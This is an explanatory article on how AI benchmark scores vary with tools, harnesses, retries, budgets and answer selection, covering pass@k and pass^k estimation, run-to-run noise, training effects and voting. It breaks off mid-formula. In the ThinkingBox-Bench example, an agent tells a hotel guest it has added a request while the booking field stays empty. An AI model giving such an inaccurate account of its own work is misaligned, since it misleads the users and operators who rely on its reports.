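# Reporting AI capability results with and without tools and retries

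## What an AI benchmark score is a score of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, such as a few hundred science questions with an answer key, or a few hundred software bugs with tests that pass once the bug is fixed. Developers and outside evaluators run a model on the tasks and publish the percentage it gets right, which customers, journalists and governments use to compare models. That percentage depends on the model, but also on whether the model could run code or search the web, how many tries it had, how long each try could last, and who picked the answer to submit.

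The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in July 2025 that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help the tool gets, and with how its owners report the result. People tend to treat it as a single quantity, he wrote, so that a task is either within reach of current tools or out of it. He illustrated this with an analogy to a school competition, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as OpenAI and Google DeepMind were announcing gold-medal scores for their models. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reprints his thread of posts in full.

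At the IMO, each country enters six high school students and a team leader, who is often a professional mathematician. On each of two days, the students have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. They may not talk to one another or to the leader. In 2025, a gold medal required at least 35 of 42 points, the equivalent of five perfect answers out of six.

The format could be changed to give the students several days for each problem. (In Tao's science-fiction version, they keep their four and a half hours but spend them inside an expensive machine in which years go by.) The leader could rewrite the questions beforehand in a form the students find easier, or give them calculators, algebra software, proof checkers, textbooks and internet access. All six students could work on the same problem and tell each other about their dead ends, while the leader steers them towards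 promising approaches and away from hopeless ones. They could all hand in their solutions to the leader, who submits only the best. If nobody has a good solution, the leader could quietly withdraw the team, so that no one learns it took part.

The students still write every solution. Yet Tao thought that a team that could not count on bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these rules. Picking the best script and withdrawing in silence are unusual because they only change which work the jury sees, without making any student better at any problem.

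Tao concluded that without a controlled test whose method the competing teams had not chosen, readers should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and the human contestants. Graders can mark a proof without knowing how it was produced. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), a Scientific American article by the Johns Hopkins University mathematician Emily Riehl, quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether any human had been involved.

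Mowshowitz, who writes a commentary on AI, granted the objections but thought they mattered less than they seemed to. He argued that almost any high school student would still score zero with nearly all of Tao's aids, except for the internet, a proof checker or a hint that gives away the solution. And if a company runs many lines of work in parallel, an AI system can do that in real use too. He concluded that the conditions matter mainly for comparing models within a fairly narrow band of ability. He is right about the size of the achievement, since the aids amplify an ability that must already be there. But most people want benchmark scores in order to compare models, and a band that is narrow relative to the whole range of human talent can easily contain all the leading models.

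A year later, the same difficulty arose with much harder problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks: some tools, at some expense, with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields, at some success rate and level of quality. Each way of filling the blanks gives a different claim, and evidence for one may not support another. According to Tao, most of the public evidence leaves blanks unfilled, because people announce successes but not failures and often omit the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost.

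Tao points to one exception, the First Proof project, which gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Even this result should be reported with the explanation that seven is the number of problems solved by at least one of the four systems, not the score of any single system.

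### From a line of text to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software first splits the input text, called the prompt, into tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, which the software represents as an integer that refers to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens from the input tokens, one at a time, and the software turns the new tokens back into text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can use in one call. In Codex, the model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt has to include whatever the model needs from the conversation so far.

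Many models also produce reasoning tokens before they answer, in which they break the problem down and try out approaches. According to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's technical documentation, developers who call the models through OpenAI's interface cannot see these tokens, but the tokens still fill the context window and OpenAI bills for them as output. For o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's 2025 models, users get at most a summary of the reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Two three-line answers may therefore rest on very different amounts of work. Evaluators can usually adjust the amount of reasoning through a setting called reasoning effort.

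On its own, the model can only output text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a harness, the software that builds its prompts, runs its tools, stores its memory and controls when it retries or stops. Many sources call this a scaffold. A tool is anything the model can call on during a run, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a proof checker.

In Bolin's example, a programmer asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with directions for calling each one, a note on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the programmer's request. The model outputs either a finished reply or a request for a tool call. Here it outputs a request to run a command that prints the contents of the file. The harness runs the command, adds the printed text to the end of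 the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a reply with no tool call. By then the main result is usually in the edited files, and the reply only reports it.

A long loop can overflow the context window. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the record of the conversation with a much shorter one once it passes a certain length. The model no longer has access to anything the shorter version leaves out.

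With the loop running, the model has become an agent, a system that takes actions and adjusts to their results. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair, model plus harness, and list six jobs for the harness: showing the model its surroundings, managing the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing work and checking it. None of these is settled by the choice of model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws the consequence for testing, which is that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. (Anthropic keeps a separate name, evaluation harness, for the program that hands out the tasks and adds up the marks.)

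### One task, six setups

A hypothetical benchmark task is to count the ways to place sixteen queens on a 16-by-16 chessboard so that no queen attacks another and all four corner squares are empty. The answer is a single whole number, which the grader, the part of the test that marks the work, compares with an answer key.

**A cold run** is one attempt with no tools, no web access and no earlier work to draw on, within a stated token limit, for example 2,000 tokens. Without the rule about corners, this is an old puzzle with a published count of 14,772,512. The model may well have learned that number in training, but it is the wrong answer here, and 2,000 tokens leave little room to correct the mistake.

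Raising the limit to 100,000 reasoning tokens gives the model room to find a shortcut. Any two corners share a row, a column or a long diagonal, so at most one corner can hold a queen, and by symmetry the four corners contribute equally. The answer is therefore 14,772,512 minus four times the number of arrangements with a queen in one particular corner. The model gets this far with computation alone, but counting those arrangements means going through many millions of partly filled boards, and it runs out of tokens long before it finishes.

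**Code execution.** With a code interpreter, the model writes a short program and the harness runs it. This also adds computation, but a processor does the counting, without skipping or repeating steps. The model has to write a correct program but no longer has to carry it out. If the run has ten minutes of processor time, a program that uses the corner shortcut should finish, while one that counts every arrangement from scratch may not, so the model's reasoning can still affect the score.

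**Web access.** With a search engine instead of an interpreter, the model finds the table of counts for the ordinary puzzle. It then only has to subtract if someone has also published the counts with a queen in the corner, or copy the answer if someone has posted this exact question with its answer. The web adds information, and the grader gives full marks in either case because it checks only the final number.

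Suppose the model has the interpreter again and makes **ten separate attempts, with the best one chosen**. A model's output varies from run to run, so one program mixes up its diagonals, another is too slow, and four of the ten, say, print the right number. Extra attempts add luck by giving the model more chances to produce a right answer. Something also has to choose the best attempt. If the evaluator counts the task as solved whenever any of the ten numbers matches the answer key, the evaluator is using the key to choose. If the harness submits the most common number, or has a second model read the ten programs, the workflow includes some judgement of its own. Riehl, in Scientific American, compares the practice to several students who work separately and then meet to submit only the strongest solution.

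**A full agent working for several hours** has the interpreter, the web and a folder for notes. It first tests its program on the ordinary 8-by-8 board, where the known count is 92, gets 88, and finds the fault in how it handles diagonals. The corrected program gives the expected 76 for the small board with the corners barred. The full-size run is too slow, so the agent rewrites the program, saves partial counts to a file as it goes, and submits the next number that passes its checks. The folder serves as memory that outlasts the context window, and the 8-by-8 board serves as a verifier, something that checks an answer before the agent submits it. Part of the judgement may come from whoever wrote "test on a small case first" into the harness's instructions. If an engineer looks in during the third hour and mentions symmetry, the result also includes human help, as when the team leader in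 Tao's example enters the exam room.

Cost can differ greatly between the two ends of this series. The blog post *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* summarises an Anthropic experiment in which one prompt took 20 minutes and cost $9 when the model worked from it directly. Under a harness with three cooperating agents, the same prompt took six hours, cost $200, and produced something that worked.

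### The score as a function

All of this fits in one line:

S = f(M, H, T, k, B)

A benchmark score S depends on the model M, the harness H (including its prompts and its way of selecting an answer), the tools T, the number of attempts k, and the budget B in tokens, money, steps or time. The tasks and the grader stay fixed. S is the average, over all the tasks, of the chance that the submitted answer passes. Since outputs vary between runs, a published percentage is an estimate of that average from the runs the evaluator performed.

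| Setup | Harness (H) | Tools (T) | Attempts (k) | Budget (B) | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold run | one prompt | none | 1 | 2,000 tokens | (baseline) |
| More reasoning | one prompt | none | 1 | 100,000 tokens | computation by the model |
| Code execution | tool loop | interpreter | 1 | 100,000 tokens, 10 minutes of processor time | exact computation outside the model |
| Web access | tool loop | search | 1 | 100,000 tokens | information |
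| Ten attempts | tool loop, selection | interpreter | 10 | ten times the code-execution budget | luck, and judgement in the choice |
| Full agent | tool loop, notes, tests | interpreter, search | 1, with retries inside it | several hours | memory and judgement, on top of the rest |

The table has no column for the model because the model is the same in every row. A headline of the form "model X scores Y" on some benchmark specifies M but not the other four. Two such headlines about the same model can therefore give different scores and both be correct. When the models are different, the gap in scores may come from the models or from one company having built a better harness.

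A reader also can't correct for the harness by subtracting a standard amount, because its effect depends on the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the harness makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. To measure what one factor contributes to a score, an evaluator has to vary that factor and hold the others fixed.

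Model capability is what a model can do under a stated minimal setup that is the same for every model compared. Workflow capability is what a model can do together with its tools, harness, retries and any human help. Claims about either describe something real. Someone who plans to use the full agent needs to know how often the full agent succeeds, and the model's score under the minimal setup is a poor guide to that.

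Evaluators need both kinds of number, and they set up the test differently for each. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers always to mark answers by the same criteria, but not always to generate them the same way. To find out whether a prompt suits one model better than another, they should hold prompts and settings constant. To find out what a model is capable of, they may have to adapt the prompt to it, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a good one. Drawing out a model's performance in this way is called elicitation. Too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, while too much of it on the questions later used for scoring fits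 the setup to the test.

### Settings in a cold run

Even a run without tools or retries depends on the prompt and token limit someone chooses. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a simple benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The programs word the instructions differently, and only two ask the model to work step by step. Their default temperatures, which set how much randomness goes into choosing each token, range from 0 to 1.

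When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It did not find the differences statistically significant. If each question counts as an independent draw, a score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points, and Epoch AI saw swings of this size between runs of the same program. The wording of the prompt therefore probably matters little for a modern reasoning model on a simple test. Format can still matter a good deal. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) warns that models trained to expect a particular layout of instructions and turns may fail dramatically when a test feeds them raw text instead.

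The token limit can lower a score more, because the grader marks a question wrong when the limit cuts the model off before it reaches an answer. One version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA-Diamond properly, but Epoch AI found that several companies selling access to the model set a lower limit. Others cut answers off below the limit they advertised. In one case the instruction setting the reasoning effort never reached the model, so its low, medium and high settings all performed alike. None of these runs used a tool or the web.

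## Repeated attempts: succeeding once, on average, or every time

If a model answers a question correctly on three tries out of ten, the result may count as 30%, a success or a failure, depending on the metric. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. All three are averaged over tasks. An attempt here is a complete run from a fresh start, so an agent that reads an error message and corrects its program within one run is still on its first attempt.

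Suppose a model has probability p of solving a particular task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. For that task, pass@k is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is p^k. Both equal p when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, so neither figure means much unless the evaluator states k.

In practice p is unknown, so an evaluator makes n attempts at the task and counts c successes. The obvious approach is to substitute c/n for p, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. For three successes in ten attempts, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.832.

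A better method is to imagine drawing five of the ten recorded attempts at random. There are 252 ways to do this, and 21 of them pick only from the seven failures. The other 231 include at least one success, so the estimate is 231/252, or 0.917. In general, for each task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The evaluator then averages over all tasks.

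The plug-in method in effect draws the five attempts with replacement. The same failure can then be drawn more than once, so all-failure draws are too common and pass@k comes out too low on average. Pass^k comes out too high on average, because the same success can also be drawn more than once. With three successes in ten attempts, the counting formula gives a pass^5 of zero, since there are not five successes to draw, while the plug-in method gives 0.002. The counting formulas are unbiased for any k up to n, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but an estimate from one set of ten attempts can still be far off.

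These scores came from research on code generation, where tests can check each attempt automatically. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode into C++ and reported a "success rate at B", the share of programs their system got right within B trials. This rate rose from about 25% for the system's first choice to 44.7% with 100 trials. The trials were not independent, because the best version of the system used compiler errors to decide what to try next.

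Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave pass@k its present form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested an early OpenAI model, also named Codex, on 164 short Python problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. They made 200 attempts per problem and used the counting formula, because scoring a single batch of k attempts gives a noisy figure. They found that the best temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one attempt has to work.

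*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. A customer who wants to change a flight needs the agent to be reliable, whereas a programmer with a good set of tests can keep generating code until something passes.

### The same average with a different spread

Two hypothetical models can both have a pass@1 of 30% and be quite different to work with. The first has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, about 97%, and its pass^10 is 0.3^10, which is nearly zero. The second always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 and pass^10 are also 30%. Retrying helps only the first model, but someone who knows which tasks the second can solve can rely on it for those tasks.

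Real benchmarks fall between the two. Chen and colleagues print three of their problems with the model's chance of solving each in one attempt, which was 90% for adding one to every number in a list, 17% for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for undoing a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. The average is 36%. With 100 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first two problems at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the third, for a pass@100 of about 80%. Pass^10 is about 12%, nearly all of it from the first problem.

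### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this spread for 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The team, from Microsoft and four universities, built ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records, follows the company's written policy and changes a database.

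Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field in the booking record is still empty. The grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so this attempt fails, however good the conversation looked. The agent may take its steps in any order as long as the final records are correct.

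Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting each attempt from a clean copy of the database. The results for five of the models are below.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20, as published | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
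| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 ranks first of the 18 models on pass@1 and pass^20, but ninth on pass@20. Kimi-K3 ranks first on pass@20 and sixth on the other two. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1, eleventh on pass@20 and second on pass^20.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 nearly match the hypothetical pair. Their pass@1 scores are less than a point apart, well within the margin of error. But GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt for 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 was that consistent on only 99. If staff can check the agent's work and run it again, Kimi-K3 will eventually complete many more tasks than GPT-6 Astra.

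If each request arrives only once, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 both get about 42% of them wrong, so GPT-6 Astra's higher pass^20 doesn't by itself make it the safer choice for a company that lets the agent work unattended. However, GPT-6 Astra's failures fall mostly on the same tasks. A company can find those tasks by testing and send them to a person, to the extent that its real requests resemble the test. Kimi-K3's failures are scattered over most of the benchmark, so testing doesn't produce a comparable list of tasks to send to a person.

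The published pass^20 figures need careful reading because they depend on the estimator. With 20 attempts per task and k set to 20, the counting formula gives one for a task solved every time and zero for any other, so pass^20 is the share of tasks solved 20 times out of 20. Li and colleagues say they use the plug-in estimate instead, because giving zero to every task with even one failure barely separates the weaker models. Under the plug-in estimate, a task solved 19 times out of 20 still adds 0.36 of a task to the total.

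This raises Kimi-K3 from 13.4% (68 of 507) to 17.6%, and GPT-5.4 from 25.2% to 30.6%. Microsoft reported 25.25% for GPT-5.4 when it first released the benchmark, with the same 128 tasks solved every time. Claude Opus 5's published 47.53% equals 241 of 507, so it also seems to be a strict count, which includes only tasks solved every time. The paper's headline comparison of 47.53% with 17.60% therefore probably mixes two scoring methods. On the strict count, the gap is wider, at 47.5% against 13.4%.

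Some of the drop from pass@1 to pass^20 comes from the test and not from the agent, because a fault anywhere in the test can break a run of twenty successes. The team counts technical errors, such as a failed call to the model's server, as failed attempts. In a sample of 9,157 conversations that it audited for another purpose, 63 ended in such an error. If that rate of 0.7% applied to every task, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^20 of about 87%. Results also vary because the simulated customer, which is itself a language model, words its replies differently each time.

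The gap is already large with three attempts. On *E-Bench* (2026), another test of agents that change live records, Kimi-K3 solved 73.79% of tasks on average, 87.62% at least once in three attempts and 58.82% all three times. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks such as writing tests and reorganising code. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's own harness, scored 43.5% on pass@1 and 29.2% on pass^3. The difference between Kimi-K3's 58.82% on *E-Bench* and its 17.60% on ThinkingBox-Bench should not be read as a difference in reliability, because the tasks are different and three successes in a row are much easier to get than 20.

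### One run per task

Pass@1 is a probability, but developers and researchers often report it from a single run of each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, examined how much that matters on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test that Epoch AI used to compare harnesses. They ran every combination of three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

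Across the ten runs of each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing in the setup changed. Qwen3-32B in one harness, for example, averaged 23.9%, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, and a developer could have published either extreme in good faith.

The range of ten runs overstates the usual error because it uses only the highest and lowest scores. The standard deviation between runs is a better measure. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, which is still large compared with the improvements people report. If two equally good agents each get one run, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their scores will differ by at least two points about a third of the time.

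A single run is a noisy measure because it scores each task as either a zero or a one, even when the model has a 30% chance of solving it. Averaging over 500 tasks cancels out much, but not all, of this error. If the model had a 30% chance on every task, its total score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, whereas if it always solved the same 30% of tasks and never solved the rest, every run would give the same score. A single run is therefore least reliable for models whose pass@k and pass^k are furthest apart, and it isn't enough to tell which models those are.

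Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to 0 to remove variation between runs. The model then always takes the most likely next token, so in principle two runs should be identical. But Bjarnason and colleagues found as much variation at temperature 0 as at the models' recommended settings, and in some cases more. Computers round off the calculations behind each token, and the rounding can change with the hardware and with how the server groups its requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

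A single different token can change the rest of an agent's run. The team describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task in Django, a framework for building websites. The model wrote the same first 93 tokens in both. In the first run, it then planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it planned to check the Django source, searched a whole folder, learned more about how the code was organised and solved the task.

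Temperature 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to get repeatable results would have measured a much weaker agent, and its scores would still have varied between runs.

More runs make small gains easier to detect. Each agent needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of two points, at the usual 5% significance level and with the median amount of noise. Detecting a gain of one point takes 36, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. The team admits that few academic groups can pay for that, but a single run is often enough to show a gain of ten points.

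Running each task more times does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5's pass@1 on ThinkingBox-Bench is based on 10,140 attempts, but its 95% confidence interval still runs from 62.8% to 70.2%, because a different set of 507 similar tasks might have been easier or harder. When two models are tested on the same tasks, comparing them removes some of this uncertainty.

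### When training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256

Pass@1 and pass@k can also move in opposite directions as a developer trains a model. Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) traces the debate about the effects of this training to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which found that the trained model was ahead of the original, or base, model on a single attempt, but that the base model had overtaken it by 256 attempts. The debate is about whether the training teaches a model to solve new problems, or only to solve more reliably the ones it could already solve sometimes.

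Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the reversal "pass@k inversion" and looks for the problems that cause it. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, three times on competition mathematics from the Omni-MATH collection, using a different random seed each time. The base model and each trained model then made 256 attempts at every test problem.

| Omni-MATH test problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
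|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| After training (average of three) | 25.1% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |

Training multiplied pass@1 by about two and a half, but the trained models no longer had a lead at 256 attempts. The 0.8-point fall there is about as large as the variation between the three trained models, so on its own it is weak evidence that training reduced performance. It is better evidence that training brought no improvement at that number of attempts.

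The stronger evidence comes from sorting problems by how often the base model solved them. Zhou calls a problem "boundary" if the base model solved it less than 10% of the time but had more than a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, training lowered pass@256 on the boundary problems by 39 points. The size of that loss needs checking because the paper gives an average of 654 boundary problems lost but only 201 lost across all categories. These figures can't both be right if they refer to the same set.

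Zhou's explanation starts from the training method, which has the model attempt each problem eight times and favours the attempts that did better than the others. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them because none did better than the rest. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps pushing the model towards its usual approaches, and the rare approach that works on the hard problem may disappear before training rewards it. Zhou did not follow this process step by step during training, so the explanation is only known to fit the end result.

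An example shows why such a loss barely affects pass@1. Suppose training raises the chance of solving an easy problem in one attempt from 50% to 90% and lowers the chance for a hard problem from 1% to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%. But the chance of solving the hard problem within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 12%. The easy problem was already virtually certain to be solved within 256 attempts, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56%.

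To test the explanation, Zhou changed the training to keep the model close to the base model on any problem the base model had not solved in eight tries. Pass@1 rose further, to 29.0%, and pass@256 rose to 73.0%, above the base model's score. This kind of training therefore does not always cause inversion. Inversion also did not appear on MATH500, an easier set, where ordinary training raised pass@1 from 34.5% to 74.1% and pass@256 from 96.2% to 97.2%.

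*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as shifting weight between strategies that many problems share. It proves that once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. This need not lower overall pass@k, but if the loss reaches the hardest problems, the base model's pass@k must exceed the trained model's at some k.

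In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), three training methods all beat the base model at every k tested, over five mathematics benchmarks. This looks like a counterexample, but the tests stopped at 32 attempts, and by then the most common method's lead had shrunk from 23 points to 7. Zhou's trained models were still ahead at 64 attempts.

The token limit can also affect whether two models' pass@k curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* compares a trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, the curves did not cross. With 16,000 they crossed, but by too little to rule out chance, and with 32,000 the crossing was statistically sound.

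Neither figure, therefore, is an adequate measure of a model's capability by itself. Pass@1 is the right measure for someone who asks once and uses the answer, and Zhou's training improved it greatly. Pass@256 is closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all, which matters to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and reliably recognise a correct answer. For that person, the same training had no benefit on average and probably did harm on the hardest solvable problems.

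Pass@256 can overstate a model's ability even when it is used only to measure which problems the model can solve at least once. Checkers for mathematics problems like these typically compare only the final answer with the answer key, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number counts as a success, and 256 attempts give the model many chances to produce one.

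## Choosing which attempt to submit

Someone who uses a model for real work has to pick one attempt, so a high pass@k helps only if that person, or the harness, can recognise a right answer. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is right. No method of selecting which attempt to submit can score higher than the coverage of the attempts it chooses from.

Only the evaluator has the benchmark's answer key, which makes it possible to choose a correct attempt whenever there is one. On multiple-choice tests, coverage measured with the key means very little, because a program that guesses at random among four options has a 99.7% chance of picking the right one at least once in 20 tries.

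Some users do have an automatic check. Programmers often have a test suite, and a mathematician who writes a theorem in a formal language such as Lean can run a proof checker on every attempt. But *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean can't process every mathematical proof. A test suite, too, covers only the cases its author thought of. The user's tests may also be weaker than the benchmark's. SWE-bench holds back the tests that decide whether a bug is fixed, and a programmer who discovers a bug usually has no such test yet.

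A majority vote requires only the attempts themselves. The harness submits the most common answer, even if it appears in less than half of the attempts. Any user can do this when the answer is a number or a letter, but two good programs or essays rarely match word for word. A judging model can also handle programs and essays, by scoring each attempt or comparing attempts in pairs. Almost any user can pay for a judging model, but it makes mistakes.

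### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that coverage can keep rising with more attempts while selection barely improves. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The team also selected answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement any of these methods made in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Their success rates had levelled off at around 100 attempts.

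The models in that experiment are now very old, and some of the coverage was probably luck, because the grader checked only final answers. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt but reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts.

Coverage also rises more slowly than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculated from the same data that the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

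On programming tasks, Brown and colleagues treated coverage as usable performance because tests can identify a working program. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. With five attempts per bug, DeepSeek also fixed more bugs than GPT-4o did with one (29.6% against 24.0%), at less than a third of the cost. Both comparisons hold for a user whose tests are as good as the benchmark's, but for anyone else, 56% and 29.6% are upper limits.

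### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 30% of its attempts give different wrong answers that rarely repeat.

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

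Voting over a few attempts helps a little because it eliminates the scattered answers. With more attempts, the vote shares approach the true proportions, and the wrong answer, at 40%, beats the correct one, at 30%. An evaluator with the answer key counts the problem as solved almost every time, while a user who relies on the vote nearly always gets the same wrong answer, which a thousand attempts appear to support.

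As the evaluator samples more attempts, the vote on each problem converges on the model's most common answer. The benchmark score therefore converges on the share of problems whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

They measured this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 256 attempts per problem by the very small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Coverage reached 88%. The vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, still much better than the model's score of about 27% with a single attempt. The right answer won more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems that the vote got right, the wrong answers were scattered enough for the right one to win with half the votes or fewer.

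The gap was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where coverage was 100% and the vote scored 87%. In both cases the average score leveled off without falling, so the harm that the paper's title refers to is on individual problems like the one in the table.

Their other limit, the correlation ceiling, puts a number on the uncertainty that repeated attempts can't remove from a benchmark score. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts at it are worth only

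n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, ρ was 0.48. Ten thousand attempts at one problem therefore say about as much about the model's average score as single attempts at two different problems. An evaluator who wants a more precise average should add problems. This ceiling has no bearing on whether a user can pick the right answer.

### A checker that is usually right

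A verifier that looks accurate can still accept mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, on a problem where 1% of attempts are right. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. If the harness submits the first attempt that the verifier accepts, that attempt has a 90 in 585 chance of being right, or about 15%.

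More attempts don't help. The first acceptance comes after about 17 attempts on average, and allowing 500 raises coverage to 99% but leaves the accepted answer just as likely to be wrong. Iyengar gives the general formula. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones it accepts, the chance of submitting a right answer within N attempts is

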